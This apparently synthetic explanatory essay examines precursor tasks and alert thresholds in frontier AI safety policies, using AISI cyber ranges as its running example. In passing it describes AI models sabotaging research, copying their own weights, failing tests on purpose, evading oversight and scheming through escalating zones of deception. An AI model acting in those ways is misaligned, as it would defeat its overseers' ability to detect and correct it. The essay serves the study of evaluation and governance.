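# Precursor tasks as early warnings of dangerous AI capabilities

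## What a precursor task is and what it has to show

A precursor task is a test that is easier than a particular dangerous ability and that an AI model should pass some time before it acquires that ability. AI developers and the government institutes that examine their models use these tasks as early warnings. If the newest model fails, they take this as evidence that the dangerous ability is still some way off, and if it passes, they look more closely or bring in safeguards. The abilities that worry them include breaking into computer networks without human help and guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon.

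The practice is part of the safety policies that the leading AI companies began to publish in 2023. These policies name capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as model capabilities, fixed in advance, at which additional safety measures become necessary. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the arrangement as a conditional promise: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. He calls capability X a "tripwire capability". The term refers to the threshold itself, which is a little misleading because a tripwire sounds like something one meets before reaching the danger. The easier tests that come before the threshold are separate.

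### Why a test at the threshold comes too late

For some dangerous abilities, nobody can run a direct test. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the ideal experiment for biological weapons, which would give novices basic equipment and the AI model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. The nearest practical substitute is what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For example, the model might walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is still slow and expensive. A cheaper test can provide much of the same information if success on it is a prerequisite for success on the limit eval, since a model that does badly on the cheaper test probably lacks the dangerous ability too.

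Even a perfect direct test would detect a dangerous capability only once a model had it, and safeguards take a long time to build. Users can still persuade models to drop their refusals, and Karnofsky points out that nobody can promise a fix by any particular date. A thief who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run the model and remove its refusals, and protecting the weights takes planning and staff. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that its security teams and several others had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

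Developers also test at intervals, and a model in training, or its successor, can improve considerably between assessments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore sets its alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

A model can also cause harm before its public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, describes how outsiders might steal an unreleased model and how employees might misuse one. A model with unintended goals could also sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's machines, possibly during training. A test just before release comes too late to warn of any of this. Training is also harder to undo than release, because a developer who withdraws a model from the public still holds weights that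 someone can steal.

How early the warning has to come depends on the danger. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguish misuse by people from harm by a model acting on its own. With misuse, a developer who discovers the dangerous ability after training can still withhold the model, provided nobody steals it. A model that acts against its developer may already have done the damage during training or internal use, so the warning has to come from an earlier, weaker model.

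### A network attack as the running example

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs two kinds of cyber test that illustrate these terms. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each exercise tests one specific skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades these exercises at four levels of difficulty, the highest of which is expert. The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from end to end. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a range named "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours.

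The *target capability* in this example is the ability to take over a small company's network without human help, once the model is inside it. The range is the closest available test of that ability, but it is easier than a real attack because it has no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off security alerts. For this reason, AISI says it cannot tell whether a model that completes the range could attack a well-defended system. The single-skill exercises are the *precursor tasks*.

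Suppose a developer decides to act as soon as a model solves half of the expert-level exercises, a figure invented for this example. This is the *alert threshold*, the score on the precursor tasks that triggers closer assessment or safeguards. The *safety buffer* is the gap in capability between a model that just reaches this score and one that can take over the network. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls for a similar buffer in a government-led project, between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would pause the work.

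*Lead time* is the calendar time between the alert and the arrival of the target capability. The same buffer gives less lead time when capabilities advance faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks the length of cyber task, measured in an expert's working time, that the best models complete with 80% reliability. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded even the faster trend. A buffer of two doublings would give 16 months of lead time at the slower pace and a little over 9 at the faster.

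According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved such exercises 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer who had treated the first expert-level success as the alert would have had roughly a year at most before a model completed "The Last Ones".

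The alert can go wrong in two directions. In a *miss*, a model can take over the network although it never reached the alert threshold on the exercises. In a *false alarm*, the model reaches the threshold while the takeover is still far beyond it, or never comes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from a company that evaluates models, offers a reason to expect false alarms in this domain: models commonly do well on individual tasks and then fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. (Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks understate the risk. The failure it describes would seem to point the other way, since the single-task score then flatters the model.)

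A miss is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm costs a developer money, causes delay, and may make the developer less willing to believe the next alarm. A miss leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards meant for it. It also tends to create *false reassurance*, which is unfounded confidence that a model is safe because it failed the precursor tasks. That confidence can be unfounded even when the model is harmless, if a dangerous model would also have failed the tasks.

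### The five premises

A developer who sees a model fail the exercises may want to draw two conclusions. One is about the present: this model cannot take over the network. The other is about the future: no successor will be able to do so before the next test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, keep the two apart and list the assumptions behind each. Some of these concern other matters, such as whether evaluators have thought of every threat. What remains for precursor tasks comes down to five premises:

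1. A precursor exists, and evaluators can measure it.
2. Models pass the precursor task before they acquire the target capability.
3. The gap between the two is large enough to act in.
4. Evaluators test often enough to catch a model inside the gap.
5. A model that fails the precursor task lacks the ability, and did not fail for some other reason.

The most direct argument that precursors exist is that large skills contain smaller ones. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, define a precursory capability as a "but for" skill, meaning a simpler one without which the larger action is impossible. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to know locksmithing, which requires steady hands and a knowledge of lock mechanisms, and before any of that the thief must be able to see or feel the vault. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes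 that standards bodies list such components and treat them as "penultimate redlines". But some components are too common to serve as warnings. Eyesight is as much a precondition of the burglary as locksmithing, yet nearly everybody has it, so knowing that someone can see is almost no help in identifying a likely thief. A useful precursor must be close enough to the target capability to be informative. A test must also be able to isolate it, and AISI notes that its narrow exercises cover only some of the capabilities that matter in real attacks. A single-skill exercise can hardly test whether a model can keep a plan together over 32 steps.

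A precursor ability must arrive before the dangerous one. Failing the exercises shows that a model cannot take over the network only if every model able to take over the network would also pass the exercises. A single unforeseen route to the target would break this inference. Barnett and Thiergart grant that some orderings look safe, since a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write code with a complicated hidden back door. But they hold that nobody can currently justify such an ordering rigorously, and they are most doubtful about models acting on their own, which may find routes that no human would take. In the running example, a badly kept network may have weak passwords and old software, and a persistent model with moderate skills might get through it without ever solving an expert-level exercise.

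Nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap or how large it will be, a premise Barnett and Thiergart state bluntly. Watching only the computing power used in training does not help much. They add in their later paper that better algorithms and improvements made after training can carry a model across the gap while the computing power stays the same.

Testing only once per model release can miss later gains in capability. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI first tested could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, and reports that it completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10, up from 3.

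The same range shows why a failure needs interpretation. On its first try the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of "Cooling Tower". AISI pointed out that the result was therefore little evidence of the model's skill with industrial systems. More generally, a failure can mislead because of poor elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of memory errors called buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A model might also do badly on purpose. How much it matters if evaluators underestimate a model again depends on the danger. For misuse, they need only get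 more out of the model than attackers could, but for a model acting on its own they need to come close to its true limit. They have no way of knowing when they have done so.

### Three ways the timing can turn out

Barnett and Thiergart reduce the question of timing to three cases. In each, models become steadily more capable and are tested at regular points along the way. In the intended case, the precursor appears well before the target capability, and at least one test takes place between the two. The developer sees that models can solve expert-level exercises but that none can yet take over the network, and has time to prepare.

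In another case, the precursor comes first, but the gap is shorter than the interval between tests. If the developer tests every six months and models go from the first expert-level successes to a full takeover in four, one test may find neither ability and the next may find both. Even when the gap is longer than the interval, a model may reach the precursor just after a test, and the developer then loses nearly a whole interval of lead time before the next test.

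In the remaining case, the two skills arrive together because they have a common cause, so more frequent testing does not help. A new training method that taught models to stay on course through long and fiddly work might raise scores on the hardest exercises and on the 32-step chain at once. Before then, the two would have been only loosely connected, and the low exercise scores of earlier models would have been no good reason for reassurance. Barnett and Thiergart also include in this case a model that acquires the target capability without ever showing the expected precursor.

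They conclude that the assumptions behind the precursor approach are "poorly supported". They put the burden of proof on developers, who they think should justify each assumption before relying on it, and they find that for the most part nobody can. They do not count how often precursors have in fact come first or by what margin, and in late 2024 there were few cases to count. The assumptions may therefore still be true, in some domains or most of the time. The cyber results fit the intended order, since models solved expert-level exercises before they completed the full chain, but that is one sequence in one field. The following sections test the assumptions one by one.

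## How company frameworks and regulation place a warning line

A developer who wants early warning of a dangerous capability has to decide how far below the capability threshold to set a warning line, and what to do when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) covers both decisions more explicitly than the policies of the company's main rivals. Google published it in April 2026, and it was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

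Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It has five, with one each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and manipulating people's beliefs, and two for automated AI research. To find out how close a model is to one of these levels, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which are tests based on the specific ways it expects harm to occur. It sets the alert threshold slightly below the critical level to leave a margin until the next full assessment.

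Google may base an alert threshold on a test score, expert judgement or other information. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) had explicitly given alternatives to test scores only for AI research, where the company can observe how much models speed up its own work. The wider rule helps where nobody has a good test, but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed the threshold.

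### A warning of worse to come, or a lesser harm of its own

In April 2026 Google also added two Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the critical ones. A tracked level marks an ability that could already cause significant, but not severe, harm. In an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write that the aim is to spot less extreme risks sooner. Alert thresholds have a different purpose. They may be based on a harmless skill, such as solving a practice exercise, that matters only because a dangerous ability may follow.

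If a model sets off the alert for cyberattacks and no later model ever reaches the critical level, the alert was a false alarm. But if a model reaches the tracked level for CBRN weapons and no later model ever reaches the critical level, Google was still right to act, because the smaller attacks were dangerous in themselves.

A tracked level can also serve as a warning if models reach it before the critical one. For CBRN weapons, this order almost follows from the definitions. Both levels concern help to attackers with low to medium resources, and a model that could help them carry out a severe attack could presumably help with a lesser one too. But in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research centre GovAI objects that Google does not explain what separates significant harm from severe harm in practice. Without that explanation, nobody can say how much warning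 the lower level gives of the higher one.

The other tracked level is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google presents this level as a step below the two critical levels for AI research. But stealth and research skill are different abilities, and Google gives no argument that stealth must come first. A model might do the work of a research team while remaining easy to monitor.

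Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) used almost the same words to define a critical level, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. The stealth level is no longer classed as critical, and Google now sets alert thresholds only for critical levels. Google still tests how close a model is to the stealth level, but the framework no longer provides for a defined alert before a model reaches it.

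Both of OpenAI's tiers are levels of danger. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, High includes automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI's Astra was the first to reach that Critical level, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). A High rating may well be an early warning of a Critical one, but OpenAI requires safeguards at High because of what a High model can already do.

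Much the same is true of the two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model reaches one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the other if it can replace the few specialists, perhaps hundreds in the world, whom a well-funded team would need to make a novel weapon. The easier ability probably comes first, but it is itself catastrophic, so it makes a poor first warning. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, comes closer to a pure warning tier. It starts with inexpensive preliminary tests and lists "pre-hazard thresholds" separately from the hazardous ones.

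### How far below the threshold

The early policies measured the distance between the warning line and the threshold by the amount of training. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The pass mark on the early warning tests had to leave a buffer large enough to cover the gap between two rounds of testing. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described the aim as testing often enough to have notice before a model reached the threshold.

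Anthropic began from the same idea. At the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, it described testing at regular intervals as training compute grew. Its first policy also lowered the warning line by allowing for further training and better tools, since a thief or a determined user might make such improvements. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and counted a model as ASL-3 even if it still needed these improvements to show the dangerous ability, provided that they cost less than 1% of the original training (Anthropic, 2023).

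The other allowance concerned models that copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic set the ASL-3 line at a 50% success rate on a list of basic tasks. It described this as an early sign of the ability, because the tests did not include anyone trying to stop the model. The capability threshold was therefore itself a precursor line, set some way below the real danger.

These measurable distances have mostly disappeared from the later versions. Google's version 2.0 replaced the sixfold interval with a promise to test regularly. Under version 3.1, Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It repeats the assessment for a later version of the model only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case for calling its risks acceptable. Google decides this from features such as the model's size and its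 scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of the early warning tests. This is more sensible than testing on a fixed schedule when little has changed. But an alert threshold is supposed to cover the time until the next full assessment, and the framework no longer states how long that is. The glossary places the threshold "marginally earlier" than the critical level, without a number.

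Anthropic moved in the same direction. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed release under the existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, a developer has to argue that its models are safe, and Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Without a specified test, there is no definite place to put a warning line below it. The table of thresholds has no separate warning tier, though in the row on automated research Anthropic says it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with milder safeguards.

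It has also become harder to measure whether a model has reached a threshold. Version 2.0 of Google's framework had two critical levels for cyberattacks. One, close to the running example of the small company's network, covered models that drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. The other covered models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.1 has a single level, for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Evaluators can at least try to estimate whether a model cuts costs tenfold. They can't tell how large the buffer below a threshold is unless they can locate the threshold.

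OpenAI's framework of April 2025 still attaches indicative scores to automated tests that it can run often and at low cost. A model that reaches such a score may already have the High or Critical capability, so OpenAI then investigates it with more thorough and expensive tests. The score gives lead time only if OpenAI sets it well below what a model with the dangerous capability would achieve.

European rules ask for a margin without fixing its size. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary means for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it choose trigger points in advance, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development, and run lighter tests at each one, for example automated ones. A trigger point is thus an occasion for testing, whereas an alert threshold is a result. The signatories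 also define tiers of risk and judge their models against them with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the test, for poor elicitation and for safeguards that fail. The Code requires that it be appropriate, and leaves the developer to work out what that means. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers founded, speaks of "leading indicators" for measurements that give early notice of this kind.)

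A fixed margin would not stay right for long, because the pace of progress changes. Suppose a developer wants 16 months of warning and measures capability by the length of cyber task that a model can complete. At the slower of AISI's two estimates of progress, the alert has to go off when models can complete tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous ones, and at the faster estimate, roughly a tenth as long.

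### What the developer has to do next

Google's planned response to an alert has become milder since 2024. In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model passed the early warning tests before the right safeguards were ready, it *would* pause further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, it wrote that the response plan *may* involve a pause. The descriptions of response plans in versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention one.

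Under version 3.1, Google responds to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the critical level, analysing the risk and drawing up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. But the framework also treats the risk from a model as acceptable if the model has reached neither a tracked nor a critical level. A model can therefore set off an alert and still be fit for release, as long as the closer assessment places it below the critical level. Because the alert alone does not prevent release, Google could release a model that has reached the critical level if the assessment underestimates it, even though the early warning was correct.

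Version 3.1 is also less clear about who makes the decision. Version 2.0 named three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would review and approve a response plan. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function" for decisions about release, and to outside experts "as needed". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the framework does not specify who is responsible for which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

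Anthropic's early policy attached the firmest consequence to a warning. In 2023 Anthropic committed to look for warning signs of ASL-3 while training ASL-2 models, and to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the security measures in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces the commitment to pause to this first version and dates the substantial rewrite of the policy to February 2026. Since then Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful to set the pace. That may be true, but a warning no longer leads to a fixed action. Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports on its models. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which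 appoints directors to the company's board, the power to request outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed a stricter scheme in 2025. It sets a red line at intolerable danger and a lower yellow line as an early warning. If a model crosses the yellow line, its developer has to strengthen safeguards and control its release, even without knowing how close the model is to the red line. If the model crosses the red line, the developer has to halt development or deployment.

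That removes a weak point, but it can also give developers a reason to set the alert late or choose a test that models are slow to pass. They can reasonably set an alert very early if it triggers only some extra testing, but have less reason to do so if it restricts a profitable product. A low line with a light response and a higher one with mandatory safeguards would avoid some of this problem. Google's alert thresholds and critical levels roughly follow this structure, but Google can move the lower line.

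### Answering an alert by moving the threshold

Google may lower or raise an alert threshold. Since version 2.0 of its framework, it has been able to lower the threshold if progress speeds up and the safety buffer becomes too small, so that the alert comes sooner. Version 3.1 adds an option for when a model has already set off the alert. If Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan may include "updating the alert threshold" to keep the buffer appropriate, which in practice means raising it. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 suggested additional assessments in this situation.

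There are good reasons for the clause. Alert thresholds begin as guesses. If closer study shows that a model that reached one is nowhere near the danger, the threshold was probably too low, and the developer should be able to correct it. A threshold that the current model has passed also provides little new information, because nearly every successor will pass it too. According to a line of Google's model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, just as Gemini 3 Pro had. If every new model sets off the same alert, staff will soon start to ignore it. Raising the threshold would make the alert informative again.

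The main objection is that a good early warning and a false alarm are hard to tell apart when the alert goes off. An alert that works as intended goes off while the model is still below the critical level, so the model being below that level is no evidence that the threshold was wrong. That judgment depends on whether the model is "distant" from the critical level, and Google gives no measure of distance. If evaluators could judge the distance reliably, they would have little need for an alert threshold.

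The running example shows how the clause could go wrong. Suppose the alert goes off when a model solves half of the expert-level exercises, and a model solves 55%. The evaluators conclude that it is far from being able to take over a network and raise the threshold to 70%. The next model solves 68%. It is more capable than the model that set off the alert, and perhaps close to being able to take over a network, but it doesn't set off an alert. The clause doesn't limit how often or how far Google can raise the threshold, so Google could raise it with each new model until hardly any buffer remained.

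Google also sets the threshold, judges the distance and makes the change, and it has a commercial interest in releasing the model. The framework doesn't require it to announce that it has moved an alert threshold. Its rule on informing governments applies to models that have reached a critical level and pose a material risk without adequate safeguards. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's newest model, Zvi Mowshowitz observes a general drift towards running many tests and then making a judgement call. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely without one. So far, he has found the practical decisions of the three leading companies reasonable.

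The older response seems safer. Additional assessments keep the first alert in force and increase scrutiny as models approach the critical level, whereas raising the threshold reduces scrutiny until the next alert. Google could add a higher threshold and still continue the extra assessments for every model above the old one, which the clause permits but does not require. A developer who raises a threshold ought at least to publish the old and new values and the evidence that the model was far from the critical level.

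### The tiers side by side

The entries for OpenAI refer to its framework of April 2025.

| Tier | Evidence that triggers it | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: alert threshold | Early warning tests, expert judgement or other information suggest that a critical level may be near | Closer assessment and a response plan, which may raise the threshold | Google, with outside experts "as needed" |
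| Google DeepMind: Tracked Capability Level | Assessment finds an ability that could cause significant but not severe harm | Assessment of the remaining risk, and safeguards in proportion to it | An internal governance function that Google does not name |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | Assessment finds an ability that could cause severe harm | Safeguards, adequate security for the weights and a written safety case before general release | An internal governance function that Google does not name |
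| Anthropic: capability thresholds | Analysis and argument, with no tests fixed in advance | The company's planned safeguards and a published Risk Report | Anthropic; its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review |
| OpenAI: indicative score | Result on an automated test | More thorough investigation | Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI: High | Finding that the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Adequate safeguards before release | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
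| OpenAI: Critical | Finding that the model could open up new routes to severe harm | Adequate safeguards during development as well | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| EU Code of Practice: trigger point | A date, an amount of compute or a stage of development chosen in advance | Lighter tests, such as automated ones | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
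| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI: yellow line | Early warning indicators | Stronger safeguards and controlled release | The developer, if it adopts the proposal |

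## Choosing the task: necessary components and correlated indicators

Before setting an alert threshold, a developer has to choose a task to set it on. Usually, a specialist breaks down the target capability by listing the steps a person would take from beginning to end, grouping them by skill, and asking whether a small test could isolate each skill. For the running example, AISI's simulated company network, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) already groups the 32 steps into 9 milestones. The skills a model needs to reach the protected database are all candidate precursors: scouting the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials, moving from one machine to another and working out how unfamiliar software functions.

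A developer can also use test results to find tasks on which scores have risen together with the target capability. These tasks need not test skills an attacker would ever use, so school mathematics might qualify.

The two ways of choosing a precursor task give different reasons to trust its warning. A *necessary-component precursor* tests a skill that the target capability is thought to require, so the case for it depends on how the dangerous activity works. An *indicator task* is supported by statistical evidence that its scores have tended to rise with the target capability in the models tested so far. A single task can have both kinds of support, but they fail in different circumstances.

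### "But for" skills and zones of proximity

Pistillo and Stix took their idea of "but for" skills, such as the burglar's locksmithing, from event trees, the diagrams nuclear engineers use to trace how smaller events could lead to an accident. They treat precursors as parts of the dangerous capability and contrast them with the thresholds in company policies, which are levels of capability that need not be causally connected to one another.

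Because each part depends on simpler ones, Pistillo and Stix can arrange the parts in zones progressively closer to the danger. Their worked example is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the farthest zone, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. In closer zones, it can reason that people have power over it and that its goals differ from theirs. It then concludes that it needs to evade their oversight, becomes able to lie about its abilities and goals, and finally does so under strong oversight without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix want developers to tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as they find it in internal tests, and the institute to guard the information more closely as models approach the red line.

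Some of these steps are necessary almost by definition. A model can't reason about undermining its overseers without knowing that it has overseers, and deceiving people under strong oversight is a harder version of deceiving them under weak oversight. Other steps rest on guesses about psychology. A model might conceivably learn in training that hiding some behaviour is rewarded, without ever reasoning that its goals differ from its developers'. A model that reaches the middle of the scale, where it can lie about its abilities, can also deliberately fail the tests for the remaining zones.

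Companies' lists are looser. Pistillo and Stix collected several for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic's included navigating computer systems, accumulating resources, exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people. Deception would surely help, but a model might manage without it by earning money honestly and renting servers. OpenAI's list included problem solving and an understanding of programming. Both are plainly necessary, but every leading model already has them.

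*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, which proposes an official standard for such lists, acknowledges that experts may disagree about the components and that models may improve faster than anyone can update the lists. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. The paper therefore suggests starting with the components experts do agree on, through an industry body, and leaving formal standards for later. That seems workable for a field like network attacks, where people have long experience describing the steps. It helps much less with scheming, because experts agree on little about it so far.

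### What a missing component proves

If a skill P is a necessary component of a target capability T, a model without P cannot have T, but a model with P may still lack T. A failed test of P can therefore rule out T, provided the model failed because it lacks P, while a pass leaves open whether the model has T.

If a target capability has several necessary components, a model that lacks any one of them cannot have the target capability. A developer could therefore wait to raise the alert until a model has all of them. This produces the fewest false alarms, but the alert comes late, and it is reliable only if every listed component is necessary. If a developer lists five components and one is unnecessary, a model can acquire the target capability with the other four and never set off the alert. Raising the alert at the first component avoids this but produces many more false alarms.

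Even a model with every component on the list may be unable to combine them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on both the single-skill exercises and the simulated networks. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 of the exercises, at all four difficulty levels. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the exercises but did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was never among the strongest models in cyber.

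AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence, since it has far fewer ranges than exercises and can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular cyber skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. If planning was the cause, the list of components was missing the ability to coordinate the steps.

### Four ways a necessity claim can fail

The most obvious problem is that a model may be able to do the dangerous task without the chosen component, by another route such as weak passwords on a badly kept network. Evaluators can address this by defining the component by its result. Taking over a network probably doesn't require exploiting a memory error, which is only one way to gain control of a second machine, but it does require gaining that control by some means, at least if the network has more than one machine worth taking. Evaluators then need exercises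 for several of the possible methods and must count success at any of them as a pass.

A tool or a human partner may also supply the skill. In AISI's tests, the model works with Kali Linux, a collection of ready-made security tools, so it can scan a network without being able to write a scanner. The ranges also begin after the attacker has gained access, so the model doesn't have to break in, even though the attack requires it. A claim that a skill is necessary therefore has to specify who is acting. If the danger is a criminal who uses a model, it is not reassuring that the model lacks a skill the criminal already has.

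Other breakdowns describe how people work. AISI grades its exercises by the experience a person would typically need, from one to three years for an apprentice task to ten or more for an expert one. People normally learn to do the easier tasks before they reach the expert level. Models don't learn on the job this way, and they may manage something that takes a specialist years to learn while missing something a beginner would notice.

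Apollo Research, where Pistillo and Stix work, tests models for deceptive behaviour. It ran into this kind of difficulty with its own precursors for scheming, which it designed to capture necessary components such as a model's ability to reason about itself. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter keeps garbling that word. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports that without a hint, even very capable models often fail to check whether something is altering their output, and score zero. The hardest precursors were harder than the scheming tests they were supposed to precede. Reasoning about itself may still be necessary for a model to scheme, but the task also required an unusual insight that scheming does not.

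Finally, a component may be necessary but too common to be a useful warning, like a burglar's eyesight. A developer who used problem solving as a precursor of self-replication would have been on alert since the first chatbots. This problem is hard to avoid because more general components are more likely to be necessary, but passing a test for them is weaker evidence of danger. Skill at locksmithing is a better warning of burglary than eyesight, but it is easier to do without because a burglar could steal the key.

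### Predicting one score from another

An indicator task requires no theory of how the target capability works, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this correlation to build a forecasting method. They collected the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then the combination that explains most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues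 interpret the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

They predict a model's success rate on a more complex task from these three numbers:

$$Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_{m,1} + \beta_2 S_{m,2} + \beta_3 S_{m,3} + \alpha)$$

Here $Y_m$ is the success rate of model $m$, and $S_{m,1}$ to $S_{m,3}$ are its three component scores. The weights $\beta$ and the constant $\alpha$ come from fitting the formula to models that have already taken the complex test. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, though the full version also allows a slightly lower ceiling. The curve explains why an indicator could give early warning. At its lower end, a model's general ability can improve a good deal while its success on the complex task stays close to zero, so someone who watches only the complex task sees almost no change until the steep part of the curve.

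To test whether the method could forecast performance, Ruan and colleagues excluded the top-scoring tenth of models on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model acts over many rounds. They fitted the curve to the weaker models and predicted the scores of the excluded models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, with good accuracy. Programming skill had a large weight in both predictions. In May 2024 they also published forecasts for other tasks, and they later reported that these were accurate for models released over the following months, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

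This is encouraging, though the agent test left out only two strong models, and its tasks were far from taking over a network. The method also needs models that have begun to succeed at the target task or a close substitute. Without them, a developer can't fit the curve or tell which indicator score corresponds to danger.

More recent work confirms that benchmark scores are correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks to a single factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. In a three-factor analysis of 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance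 the benchmarks shared.

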